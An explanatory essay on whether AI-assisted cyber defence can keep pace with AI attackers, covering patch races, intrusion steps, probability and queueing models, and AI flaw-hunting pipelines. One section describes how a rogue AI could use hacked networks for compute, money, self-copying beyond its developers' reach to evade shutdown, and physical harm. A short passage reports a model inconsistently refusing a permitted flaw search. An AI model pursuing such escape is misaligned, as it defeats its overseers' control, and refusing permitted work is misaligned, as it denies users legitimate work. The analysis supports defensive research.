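# Whether AI-driven cyber defence can outpace an AI attacker

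## How a break-in works and how software gets fixed

In computer security, attackers try to get into computer systems without permission and defenders try to keep them out. Both sides now use AI systems, which can search code for mistakes, write attacks, write repairs and watch networks for signs of an intruder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. It cites security analyses in which AI companies report that malicious actors and groups with links to states use AI tools to help with their operations.

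Those attackers are people with tools. A rogue AI system would itself be the attacker, acting on its own or under a malicious controller, against the wishes of those responsible for it. Whether defenders with their own AI systems can stay ahead of one depends a good deal on how intruders break in and how people fix software.

### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Programmers mostly write flaws into code by accident. A flaw does no harm without an exploit, which is a working method or program that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Someone may develop an exploit years after the flaw was introduced.

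Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux operating system, followed a fairly typical course. A loose community of engineers maintains the shared source code of the Linux kernel, the core program that controls what every other program on the machine may do. Separate organisations package the kernel into the "distributions" that users install. According to CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026), an advisory from the security team of the European Union's institutions, the flaw affected every mainstream distribution with a kernel built since 2017.

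The flaw went unreported for about nine years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* credits the discovery to Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori, who used the firm's AI tool for analysing source code. Lee told the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, and the team began work on a patch, a change to software that closes a vulnerability. The patch went into the common source code on 1 April. On 22 April the team gave the flaw the number CVE-2026-31431, which identifies it in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a voluntary international catalogue of publicly known flaws. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) explain that the number lets different parties be confident they are discussing the same flaw. A flaw can have a CVE number whether or not a fix exists.

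The flaw became public on 29 April, together with a working exploit. CERT-EU warned that no distribution had shipped a repaired kernel by then. The repair had existed for four weeks, but ordinary users could only apply a temporary workaround. Within days, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and urged federal agencies to patch within two weeks, SecurityWeek reported. Microsoft had by then seen only limited exploitation, mainly people testing the published exploit, so the early harm seems to have been modest.

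A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker has not yet fixed, usually because the maker does not know of it. An n-day is a vulnerability that is public and that the maker has fixed, but that is still open on machines that have not installed the fix. Copy Fail was a zero-day until 1 April and an n-day from 29 April. Neither term fits the four weeks in between very well, because the flaw was not yet public but the fix was in source code that anyone could read, and a skilled reader can sometimes work out the flaw from the fix.

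Installation is the last stage and takes several steps. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets them out. An organisation must first know that it runs the affected software, which means keeping track of even the small libraries inside larger programs. It then decides how urgent the patch is, obtains it, checks that nobody has tampered with it, tests it, installs it, and often restarts the machine. Afterwards it must confirm that the patch took effect and keep checking, because restoring a backup can bring the old version back.

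Each step can be delayed. The organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage or update other software first. In regulated fields where human safety is at stake, the manufacturer may hold back updates until it has finished long testing and certification. Souppaya and Scarfone note that careful testing lowers the risk that a patch will disrupt operations, but gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

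As a stopgap, defenders can switch off the vulnerable feature, uninstall the program, or put the machine behind a firewall that blocks most outside traffic. Each of these shrinks the attack surface, the set of points where an outsider can try to get into a system. But only a patch or an upgrade removes the flaw completely and leaves the software's functions intact.

### The steps of an intrusion

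Exploiting a flaw is usually the beginning of a break-in. MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a catalogue widely used by security teams, sorts intruders' methods into 14 stages, from reconnaissance to "impact". Five stages are enough for most purposes. The intruder looks for a way in, enters a first machine, gains higher privileges there, moves to other machines, and then steals or damages something.

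CISA published an unusually detailed account of one such intrusion, into a US federal agency in 2024. The agency ran GeoServer, a program that serves maps and other geographic data, on machines open to the internet. On 30 June, a GeoServer flaw that let anyone run commands on the server without logging in became public. The intruders used a common website-testing tool to find that the agency's server had the flaw, and they broke in on 11 July.

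The intruders then placed web shells on the machines they reached and set up scheduled jobs that would run automatically, so that they could keep their access. A web shell is a small file on a web server that runs whatever commands the intruder sends.

A program that an intruder takes over usually runs under an account with narrow rights, so the third step is to obtain wider ones. Here the intruders tried a public exploit for a 2016 Linux flaw, an n-day that was then eight years old. They got beyond the restricted accounts at some point, though CISA could not establish how. Copy Fail is useful to an attacker at this step because it gives someone who can already run code on a Linux machine full control of it, though it does not let an outsider in. Attackers often need to use two or more flaws of different kinds in sequence, so a flaw that looks minor by itself may be the one they still need.

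The next step was lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from the first machine entered to others on the same network. From the first GeoServer, the intruders mapped the agency's internal network and guessed passwords by brute force. They reached a web server and, from there, a database server. On 24 July they also entered a second GeoServer through the same flaw as the first. CISA lists no techniques for theft or destruction in this case, so the intruders may not have reached the fifth step, although a database server is a natural place to try it.

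On 15 July the agency's monitoring software raised an alert about one of the intruders' tools on the first GeoServer, but nobody noticed. The web server had no such software. On 31 July, 20 days after the break-in began, alerts from the database server led the agency's staff to isolate it and call for help. The response was then delayed because an internal agency board had to approve the change before CISA could install its own monitoring tools. The agency had not broken the patching rules. CISA had added the flaw to its list on 15 July, and the agency's deadline had not passed when the intruders used the flaw for the second time.

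The intruders relied mostly on free, publicly available tools and a flaw that was already public. They did not need a zero-day to get in, and little in CISA's account suggests rare skill. An AI system therefore does not have to match the best human hackers to carry out an intrusion like this.

### Two clocks

A flaw thus starts a race. Take one machine with one flaw, and count time from the day the flaw enters the code:

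- attacker's time = time to find the flaw + time to build an exploit and reach the machine
- defenders' time = time to find the flaw + time to write a fix + time to test it + time to install it

If defenders take less time in total than the attacker, the exploit fails on that machine. If they take longer, the machine is vulnerable for the difference between the two times. Defenders cannot install a fix until it is released, but once it is, every attacker can see where to look and no longer has to find the flaw independently. The attacker then only has to build an exploit and reach the machine before its owner has tested and installed the patch. The patch window is the time between the publication of a flaw or its fix and the first attacks that use the flaw.

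That window can be very short. In late 2025 a researcher found a flaw in React Server Components, part of a widely used toolkit for building websites. According to its maintainers' timeline (React, 2025), the report arrived on 29 November and engineers had a fix by 1 December. They then spent two days working with hosting providers to test the fix and protect sites. They published the fix and the flaw together on 3 December, only four days after the report.

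JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's coordination centre for computer incidents, describes a break-in at one server in Japan. At 15:52 on 5 December, intruders installed coin miners, programs that use a machine's processor to earn cryptocurrency. Over the next day, other intruders added backdoors, which are hidden means of returning. Suspicious requests came from more than 100 internet addresses in three days. On the evening of 7 December, someone replaced the website with a warning, in four languages, that its owner should patch the flaw. The owner learned of the break-in from a user later that evening, about 54 hours after the first coin miner was installed. JPCERT/CC chose this case as a warning, so it is not a guide to the average. It does show that intruders can still break into a server when the software's maker fixes a flaw quickly and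 well.

A defender who loses that race may still have time to detect and expel the intruder before the intruder reaches a goal. Defenders had no chance of doing this against the coin miners, which began making money as soon as they ran. The intruders at the American agency had 20 days and, according to CISA's account, were still exploring. If the defenders had read the first alert, they could have cut that time to four days.

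AI can speed up both attack and defence, though probably not equally. It saves more time on reconnaissance and the search for flaws than on checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing patches, according to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). Those defensive tasks require several teams to work together, and a careless step can break a working system. Attackers also have a long-standing advantage, since they need only one way in and defenders must guard them all. The National Academies therefore expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, and think it could favour defenders later if investment and coordination continue. This forecast is expert judgement rather than measurement, and the same experts say that no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating AI cyber capabilities.

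In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments from the literature that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Lohn concluded that AI would strengthen some of these arguments and weaken others, but calls the assessments preliminary. Several of the defender's advantages belong to the second race: defenders design their own networks, they can watch what happens on them, and an attack takes time.

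### One rogue system among many

Lohn sorts attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders. A rogue AI system would be another kind. It might be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend, or it might follow the orders of someone malicious. It would probably exist alongside many other AI systems, some of them as capable or nearly so, and people would have set a number of these to defend networks. The question is whether the defending systems would make the rogue system's attack harder, or whether AI on both sides would leave the attacker better off than before. The question is already a practical one, because AI agents have broken into real systems. Lohn observes that insiders can do great damage with modest technical skill because they already have access. A rogue AI system that a company runs on its own network might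 have the same advantage.

Access to other networks would matter to such a system for four reasons. First, an AI system runs on computers, and more computers allow it to do more work at once. Second, access can bring in money through theft, extortion or mining cryptocurrency on hacked machines, as was happening in Japan two days after the flaw became public. The system could use that money to rent more machines or pay people. Third, if the system could copy itself to machines beyond its developers' reach, shutting down the original would no longer stop it. Most hacked machines would be of little use for this, because large AI models need specialised chips that ordinary web servers lack, so data centres would be more valuable targets. Fourth, some networks control physical equipment, such as factory machinery, building systems and the power supply, so an attack on their software can also cause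 harm in the physical world.

Defenders hope for three developments. AI systems may find flaws and write patches automatically, which would shorten the early stages of the defenders' response. Engineers may rebuild the most important software with formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, so that whole classes of flaw never enter the code. AI systems may also monitor networks continuously and read the alerts that people miss. But defenders face three obstacles. A single working exploit can be enough for a break-in, however many other flaws they have fixed. Legacy systems stay vulnerable even if AI can write patches, because their makers no longer update them or because nobody can update them without stopping the work they do. And when a patch exists, system owners may take weeks to install it, while attackers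 may need two days to exploit the flaw.

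## Why the attacker needs one flaw and the defender must close them all

A large organisation may expose hundreds of services to the internet, such as websites, mail servers and remote-access gateways. An intruder who only wants to get in does not care which of them has a flaw. Suppose that there are n exposed services, that each has a usable flaw with probability p, and that the flaws are independent, meaning that a flaw in one service makes a flaw in another neither more nor less likely. Each service is then sound with probability 1 − p, and all of them are sound with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

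- chance of at least one way in = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of an organisation's 200 services independently has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If the chance per service is 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 18%.

Making every service ten times safer thus cuts the chance of a way in by a factor of slightly less than five. A second tenfold improvement, to p = 0.01%, cuts it by a factor of nine, to about 2%. The first improvement helps less because an organisation with several ways in gains little from closing most of them. Running fewer services also helps. With 20 services at p = 1%, the chance is 18%, the same as with 200 services at p = 0.1%.

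Only an attacker who knows about a flaw and has an exploit for it can use it, so p depends on the attacker as well as the software. On the same machines, p is higher for a more capable AI attacker.

Lohn gives an example in which a defending AI system finds and deals with a million flaws and attack techniques, while an inferior attacking system finds only a thousand. The attacker still has a way in if any one of its thousand is missing from the defender's million. Lohn does not say how many flaws and techniques exist in total, but if both systems draw at random from the same pool, the formula gives the attacker's chance of success for any share of the pool the defender has covered. If the defender has covered 99%, the attacker almost certainly has something that works. At 99.9%, the attacker's chance is still about 63%, and it drops below half only once the defender has covered more than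 99.93%.

Assuming that the two systems find flaws at random is pessimistic for the defender. Lohn also considers a case where the defender's system is superior and finds everything the attacker's system finds and more, which leaves the attacker with no flaws that the defender missed. Real systems probably fall between these two cases, depending on how similarly they search.

### The steps after entry

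Inside the network the odds change. An intruder usually still has several steps to complete, and the defenders may notice at any of them. If the intruder must take k steps, and the defenders independently catch and stop each one with probability d, then:

- chance that the intruder succeeds = (1 − d)^k

If an intrusion takes five steps and the defenders have a d = 20% chance of catching the intruder at each one, the intruder succeeds about 33% of the time. With d = 50%, it succeeds about 3% of the time. The defenders need only one catch to stop the intrusion. Lohn lists "attackers only need one success" among the attacker's advantages and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" among the defender's. Both can be true because an attacker can choose among many possible campaigns but has to complete every step of the one it chooses.

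Multiplying the two chances gives a rough estimate of how often a whole attack succeeds. With 200 services at p = 1% and five steps at d = 20%, the attacker succeeds about 28% of the time. Reducing p to 0.1% lowers this to 6%, while keeping p at 1% and raising d to 50% lowers it to under 3%. The example shows that an organisation can be easy to break into but still hard to steal from. It doesn't show that monitoring is the better investment, because the inputs are invented.

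The benefit disappears when the attack is short. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read other users' private information from web servers. The servers existed to send information to users over the internet, so attackers faced few further defences. With k = 1 and d = 50%, the attacker succeeds half the time. The benefit also depends on defenders stopping the attacks they detect. Monitoring software at the American agency raised an alert that nobody noticed, so d for that step was in effect zero.

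Attackers can also try again. If each campaign has a 3% chance, 22 independent campaigns give roughly even odds of at least one success, and 100 give about 96%. AI could make attempts much cheaper and more frequent, and Lohn points out that defenders must then lower the success rate of each attempt to keep the number of intrusions constant. Attacks with fewer steps require a larger improvement in detection. To offset ten times as many attacks, defenders would have to raise detection from 50% to about 68% per step if each attack has five steps, and from 50% to 95% if it has only one.

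Repeated campaigns are unlikely to be fully independent, though. A failed attempt can reveal the attacker's tools and the machines used to launch it, and defenders share this information with one another. This hurts an attacker who needs to enter a particular network more than one who can move on to a different victim.

### Shared flaws and shared blind spots

Both formulas assume independence, and real networks often violate it. Suppose all 200 services use the same software library, and the only possible flaw is a 1% chance of one in that library. The chance that a way in exists falls from 87% to 1%, but if the flaw exists, all 200 services are open at once. The average number of flawed services is two in both cases. Correlated flaws make break-ins rarer for one organisation but much larger when they happen.

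Lohn gives reasons to expect that flaws in different systems will often be correlated. Developers reuse the same code, sometimes copying the same vulnerable example from an instruction website, and large parts of the digital world rely on a few key components. AI could make this worse, because a model that writes a large share of the world's code may repeat the same mistake throughout. Developers could instead ask AI systems to vary their designs, which would be difficult to arrange among human programmers. An attacker who searches the whole internet benefits from correlated flaws, because a single exploit gives access to many organisations.

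Correlation between detectors harms even a single organisation. Suppose every machine runs the same monitoring software, which either detects an intruder's methods at every step or misses them at every step. With d = 50% and five steps, the intruder succeeds 50% of the time instead of 3%. An intruder who logs in with a real employee's password may look normal at every step, and five detectors are no better than one if nobody reads the alerts. Assuming independence therefore tends to overstate both how easy an organisation is to enter and how good its monitoring is.

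### When both sides improve together

AI is likely to change p and d for both sides at once. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models conflicts in which attacker and defender both invest more. It predicts that growing investment first favours the attacker and later favours the defender, a pattern it calls offensive-then-defensive scaling. In these models, better tools have the same effect as more investment, since both let each side find more flaws.

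For cyberattacks, they modelled the search for zero-days. The defender's software contains N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, in units such that one unit finds one flaw on average. The expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender does not is then:

- E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N. The rest of the expression is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and each side spends one unit of effort, the attacker can expect to find 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. That number rises to 2.5 at five units each, falls back to 0.9 at nine, and reaches zero at ten.

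When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so if both search harder, the attacker finds more flaws that the defender has missed. When both put in a lot of effort, the defender finds nearly every flaw, leaving few for the attacker to find alone. To expect to find one flaw that the defender has missed, an attacker needs two units of effort against a defender who uses five, but ten against a defender who uses nine. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk round the shorter one.

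They give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. The defender must be safe at any point it covers fully. With enough investment, it must be able to cover every point. At some lower level of investment, it must leave gaps the attacker can exploit. And the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, but achieve something if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If the defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each has a 50% chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through on average, which is 2.5 out of ten or 25 out of a hundred. As both sides invest more, the number that get through grows without limit, which helps the attacker.

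Catching intruders may resemble missile defence more than it resembles finding flaws. If monitoring stops 97% of campaigns, and both sides expand tenfold without changing that percentage, ten times as many campaigns succeed. So Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that growth on both sides eventually favours the defender applies most clearly to finding flaws, and may not hold for the later stages of an attack.

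Even for finding flaws, the result needs care, because the model counts the expected number of zero-days, while an attacker may need only one. In the example with nine units of effort each, the defender has missed one flaw out of ten, and there is a 90% chance that the attacker has found it. If there are 1,000 flaws and each side finds a random 99% of them, the attacker almost certainly has at least one of the ten that the defender missed. When an attacker needs only one flaw, the stage that favours the defender seems to begin only once the defender has found very nearly all the flaws.

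Garfinkel and Dafoe also make three simplifying assumptions:

- The two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated.
- Nobody introduces new flaws during the period.
- The number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until none are left.

They report that the basic pattern holds even when discoveries are correlated or effort brings diminishing returns. Correlation favours the defender, since a flaw that both sides find is no longer a zero-day. They suggest that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws as each other more often than people using their own methods do, which would reduce the attacker's early advantage.

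The assumption of no new flaws matters more for the long run. The defender only reaches the favourable stage if it can find most of the flaws in its systems faster than developers add new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a 2005 argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaw a defender has just found, so searching for flaws does little to reduce the number they can exploit. In the model, his conclusion holds at low levels of effort but not at high ones. Which case applies depends on whether flaws run out, and answering that requires evidence from outside the model.

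### Flaws waiting in a queue

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender deals with a flaw simply by finding it. In practice, somebody still has to write and install a patch, and new flaws keep arriving in the meantime. Two papers from 2026, which share two authors, model this as a queue of flaws waiting to be patched.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue. A flaw joins the queue when somebody creates or discovers it, and leaves when defenders patch it or an attacker first exploits it. In the model, defenders can patch only a limited number of flaws in a given time. Attackers exploit flaws faster as the backlog grows, because they have more targets.

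To see what AI might do, Yun and colleagues took a simple version of the model with constant average rates and multiplied some of them by four. Without AI, five flaws arrive per unit of time and the defenders can patch 2.5. The model gives the average backlog as a percentage of a reference level.

| Case | Flaws arriving | Patching capacity | Exploits | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 42% |
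| AI speeds up both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 42% |
| AI speeds up attack only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 81% |

When AI makes both sides four times faster, the backlog stays the same but exploits quadruple, because four times as many flaws pass through the queue each month and each is as likely as before to be exploited. When AI speeds up only the attack, the backlog nearly doubles and exploits rise more than sixfold.

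These exploit figures are not quite consistent with the arrival and patch rates. In a steady state, as many flaws must leave the queue as enter it, so five arrivals and at most 2.5 patches imply at least 2.5 exploits, but Yun and colleagues report 2.06. When AI speeds up only the attack, the same calculation gives at least 17.5 exploits rather than 13.23. The comparison still holds after the correction, since exploits would rise sevenfold.

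Yun and colleagues assume that flaws arrive four times as often in both AI cases. Their gloomy result for AI on both sides comes mainly from this assumption. If flaws still arrived at five per unit of time while AI quadrupled both patching and exploitation, the defenders could patch ten flaws for every five that arrived. The queue would usually be almost empty, and exploits would fall to a small fraction of the original rate. The assumption is plausible if AI leads people to write much more code of the same quality, or while AI is uncovering a large stock of old flaws. It is less plausible once that stock has shrunk.

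Defenders may well adopt AI more slowly than attackers do, though the case where AI speeds up only the attack is an extreme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI tools lack standard methods of quality assurance. This makes them hard for defenders to adopt in critical sectors, where reliability is essential, while attackers don't have this constraint.

None of the three cases was fitted to data. Yun and colleagues fitted a more general version of their queue to the records of 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects between December 2016 and May 2024, and it closely reproduced the changing size of the backlog. Very long delays were far more common in those records than the simple version predicts. The records contain no exploits, so they can't be used to test how fast attackers win the race or how AI affects it.

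The same records suggest that the timing of patching effort matters as well as its amount. In a simulation, a learning algorithm adjusted effort to the size of the backlog without increasing the total. The average backlog fell from about 268 flaws to 147. The simulation could move work freely across more than seven years, which few real teams could do, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

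*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) makes two changes. It separates the time defenders take to discover a flaw from the time they take to patch it, and it lets attackers attract other attackers. As motivation, it cites a reported 2026 campaign in which one actor used hundreds of AI agents against newly public flaws in the print-management software PaperCut and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

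The question in their model is how many exploits an average flaw suffers before the defenders patch it. Three rates determine whether the answer is finite:

- Attacker growth is the rate at which each active attacker draws in others, minus the rate at which attackers exploit the flaw and leave.
- The discovery rate is how quickly defenders find an existing flaw.
- The effective patching rate is the rate at which defenders can patch flaws, minus the rate at which new flaws appear.

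The expected number of exploits is finite only if the growth rate of attackers is below both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate. The number of attackers working on an open flaw grows exponentially with time, while the share of flaws still open shrinks exponentially. If the number of attackers grows faster than the share of open flaws shrinks, the few flaws that stay open longest are exploited so many times that the average is infinite, even though most flaws may be exploited only a few times.

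Cosandal and colleagues work through an example with rates they chose themselves. Attacker growth starts at 0.15, the discovery rate at 0.25 and the effective patching rate at 0.20. At these rates, attackers exploit the average flaw 34 times. The researchers then suppose that AI doubles the capabilities of both sides. Attacker growth more than triples, to 0.55, because attackers join at twice the rate but leave at the same rate as before. The effective patching rate rises sixfold, to 1.20, because the rate at which new flaws appear also stays the same. But the discovery rate only doubles, to 0.50. Attacker growth now exceeds the discovery rate, so the expected number of exploits becomes unbounded.

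Discovery has become the bottleneck, so even faster patching would not help. But Cosandal and colleagues also prove that a defender with a fixed total capacity to divide between discovery and patching should make the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate. If the defenders in the example divide their doubled capabilities this way, both rates come to 0.85, well above attacker growth, and the formula gives about four exploits per flaw, compared with the original 34. This assumes that defenders can trade patching speed for discovery speed one for one, which is optimistic. Still, it suggests that the trouble in the example comes more from where the defenders apply their AI than from both sides having it.

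The infinite average also comes partly from the model's assumptions, since real attackers and machines are finite in number and interest in a flaw usually fades. If the model instead lets each attacker's power to attract others decline over time, the expected number of exploits is always finite. The two papers also disagree about what AI changes. Yun and colleagues assume that it brings more flaws, while Cosandal and colleagues hold the rate of new flaws fixed.

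Both papers take the attacker's effort as given. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) instead treats it as a choice, in a game where the defender invests first and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a vulnerability. Searching takes resources, and finding the vulnerability is worth less to the attacker if the defender will soon repair it. The attacker does best to stop searching altogether once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a threshold. This threshold rises when access is more valuable to the attacker and falls when searching takes more resources.

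Because the two rates multiply, a defender can make up for slow discovery with fast repair, whereas in Cosandal and colleagues' model each rate must be high enough on its own. The chance of compromise falls gradually as the defender approaches the threshold. It is still 50% a quarter of the way there, and 10% about four-fifths of the way. As the defender's discovery improves, an attacker may at first search harder to keep up, but this never raises the chance of compromise.

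This kind of deterrence depends on the attacker's costs. If AI makes searching ten times cheaper, the threshold rises tenfold, and the defender has to both find and fix flaws about three times faster to reach it. A rogue AI system running on stolen computers might pay very little for each additional search, which would make it hard to deter.

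## Whether AI lets defenders find flaws first, and whether flaws run out

Searching for flaws has become cheap for defenders as well as attackers. In 2026 the security startup depthfirst ran an AI agent over FFmpeg, an open-source library that many programs use to handle video, and found 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities, some more than 20 years old. The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000* gives the firm's own estimate of the computing cost, just under $50 per flaw. That estimate excludes the work of building the agent.

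Cheap searching for flaws helps defenders most if they find the ones attackers would have found, and if developers don't add new flaws as fast as old ones disappear.

### How an AI system hunts for flaws

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools, for example to run programs. Cloudflare, a company whose network handles traffic for millions of internet services, first tried pointing an agent at some code and asking it to find flaws, but got poor coverage. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company then searched more than fifty of its own code repositories with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered to invited organisations.

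A single agent working on 100,000 lines of code usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the attack surface before its context window fills up. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. When it is full, the system compresses the earlier work and may lose findings that mattered. A single agent also follows one idea at a time, while a thorough search has to test thousands of narrow ideas. Cloudflare therefore split the work among many agents:

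1. One agent reads the whole repository, with helpers for each part, and writes a guide to it. The guide explains how to build the program, where outside data enters and which parts trust which others. The agent also draws up the first list of tasks.
2. About fifty "hunter" agents work through the list at the same time. Each task pairs one kind of attack with one part of the code. A hunter might check whether a particular function can be tricked into running an attacker's text as a command. It writes a test, runs it, and revises its idea if the test fails.
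3. A separate agent rereads the code and tries to disprove each finding. It has different instructions and cannot report findings of its own.
4. Hunters flag the areas they covered thinly, and those areas go back on the list. This counteracts a tendency to keep trying the kinds of attack that have already worked. The pipeline also merges findings that have the same cause.
5. For each confirmed flaw in a shared library, further agents examine every program that uses the library. They decide whether data from an outsider can actually reach the flaw. If it can, the pipeline creates new hunting tasks in that program.

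Cloudflare considers the last of these steps the most important, because a flaw that no outsider can reach is much less urgent. The third step is there because a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Cloudflare saw far more hedged findings than solid ones, and false alarms were more common in languages such as C and C++, where programmers manage memory directly. Cloudflare tunes its pipeline to report too much so that it misses fewer flaws, and relies on the later steps to remove the false alarms.

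Microsoft's search of the Linux kernel shows how much sifting raw findings can need. It scanned part of the kernel between late May and mid-June 2026 and started with 26,502 raw findings, according to a summary in NewsBreak's *Microsoft Systems Down, Shares Fall After Hours, Planes Grounded*. According to *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026), Microsoft's researchers sent 59 reports to the kernel's developers, which led to 33 CVE numbers and 38 accepted fixes. They also demonstrated eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. That is one report for about every 450 raw findings, though the rest probably include duplicates and minor bugs as well as false alarms.

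Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a larger search that OpenAI ran in mid-October with a model it had not yet released. The first agents picked out the security-relevant code that users with few rights can reach, about 7% of the Linux kernel. Others found 2,308 possible flaws in that code within 12 hours. A third group tested each one on isolated virtual machines and triggered 1,724 of them (75%) in 30 hours. The last group wrote 1,169 working exploits, which OpenAI traced to 948 distinct flaws. Like Copy Fail, these flaws are useful only to someone who can already run code on the machine.

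The run cost $1,213,430 in model usage, or about $1,280 per exploited flaw. This is much more than depthfirst's $50, but it covers working exploits and proposed patches as well as the search. It excludes the cost of the security researchers who review each exploit and patch before anything goes to the kernel's developers. Hacking competitions have paid between $20,000 and $70,000 for a Linux exploit of this kind. At those prices the 948 exploits would have been worth $19 million to $66 million, as Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* reports. This overstates the value of the AI system's exploits, because the prizes were for something rare and nobody would pay them 948 times. Even so, many states and some criminal groups could afford a search that costs about a million dollars.

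### Why attackers can use the same methods

Everything in Cloudflare's pipeline would also work for attackers. The agents test for a suspected flaw by trying to trigger it, and an attacker's agents can do the same. Czarniak (2026) explains in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, written for Google's security consultancy Mandiant, that such tests matter because AI agents do well when the result is unmistakable. For example, an agent can test whether an input corrupts a program's memory by sending the input and checking whether the program crashes. Czarniak thinks this is why AI has found so many flaws in browsers and operating systems, where much of the code is in languages that allow memory corruption.

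Other flaws have no test like this. Suppose a company's software lets one department read another's files. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the company intended, which may not be written down anywhere. If the agent tries to exploit a suspected flaw and fails, it can't reliably tell whether the flaw doesn't exist or the attempt was badly made. This limits attackers too, but they can concentrate on flaws that are easy to test, while defenders have to worry about both kinds.

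Defenders also lack an easy test that shows a system is safe. When a search finds nothing, the code may have no flaws or the search may have missed them. At best, defenders can measure how many known flaws a search finds. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s agentic security system found four critical Windows RCE flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft did this with MDASH, the system it later used on the Linux kernel. Its engineers planted 21 flaws in private code that the models could not have seen in training, and MDASH found all 21 without a false alarm. It also found 96% of the flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over five years in one Windows component, and 100% in another.

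These scores are impressive, but they can't show that no flaws remain. A system that finds only 87% of such flaws would still find all 21 about one time in twenty. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, and the five-year test covers only flaws that somebody had already found. Even 96% may be too low. In Lohn's example of a thousand attack techniques, an attacker almost certainly gets in even when the defender has covered 99% of them.

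In an early OpenAI run, agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had gained full control through a different zero-day from the one assigned. These 20 would have served an attacker just as well, but OpenAI considered them errors because the assigned flaws remained unproven, and it added an independent check.

An attacker can also stop at the first exploit that works, while defenders have to sort through every possible flaw they are sent. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the Linux kernel's networking code, estimated that between a third and a half of 648 patches in one development cycle were low-priority changes prompted by AI. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

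### What defenders have that attackers lack

A company that writes its own software has the source code, which outsiders often don't. Microsoft (2026) notes that the code of Windows and its cloud services is private and is not in the training data of commonly available models. An outside attacker has to work from the finished program, which is much harder to read. This may already be having an effect. Attackers were known to be using only one of the roughly 1,090 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November 2026. *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026) says this makes sense because AI is better at working backwards from patches than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed-source software. Childs adds that the low number does not mean less exploitation overall.

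The advantage does not exist for open-source software such as Linux and FFmpeg, where everyone has the code. It would also disappear if an attacker stole the source code. A rogue AI running inside a software company might not need to steal it, because the company may have given it access for its work.

Defenders also have permission to attack copies of their own systems as often as they like, and they have the design documents to work from. AI helps them build better tests. OpenAI describes how engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used one of its models to set up a fuzzing lab, which feeds programs many unusual inputs to find those that cause crashes. The work took less than a day, and the firm estimated that it would normally take several weeks. An attacker can build the same lab for any program it can download. But it can't copy a company's private cloud service, so it has to experiment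 on the live system, where someone may notice.

Many AI providers block or slow down attempts to use their models for attacks, and Czarniak advises defenders to arrange authorised access. These controls do little against a rogue system that already runs outside its provider's reach. Models also sometimes refuse requests on their own, but Cloudflare concluded that these refusals are too inconsistent to be a complete safeguard. Mythos Preview refused to look for flaws in one of Cloudflare's projects, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment.

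The third advantage is early access to the best models, which gives defenders a head start on attackers. This protects people only if defenders write and install fixes before attackers get the same capability. Microsoft used its early access to Mythos Preview to find hundreds of flaws that it rated critical or important in products such as Microsoft 365 and Teams. Most of them were still unpatched in mid-May 2026, according to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed.

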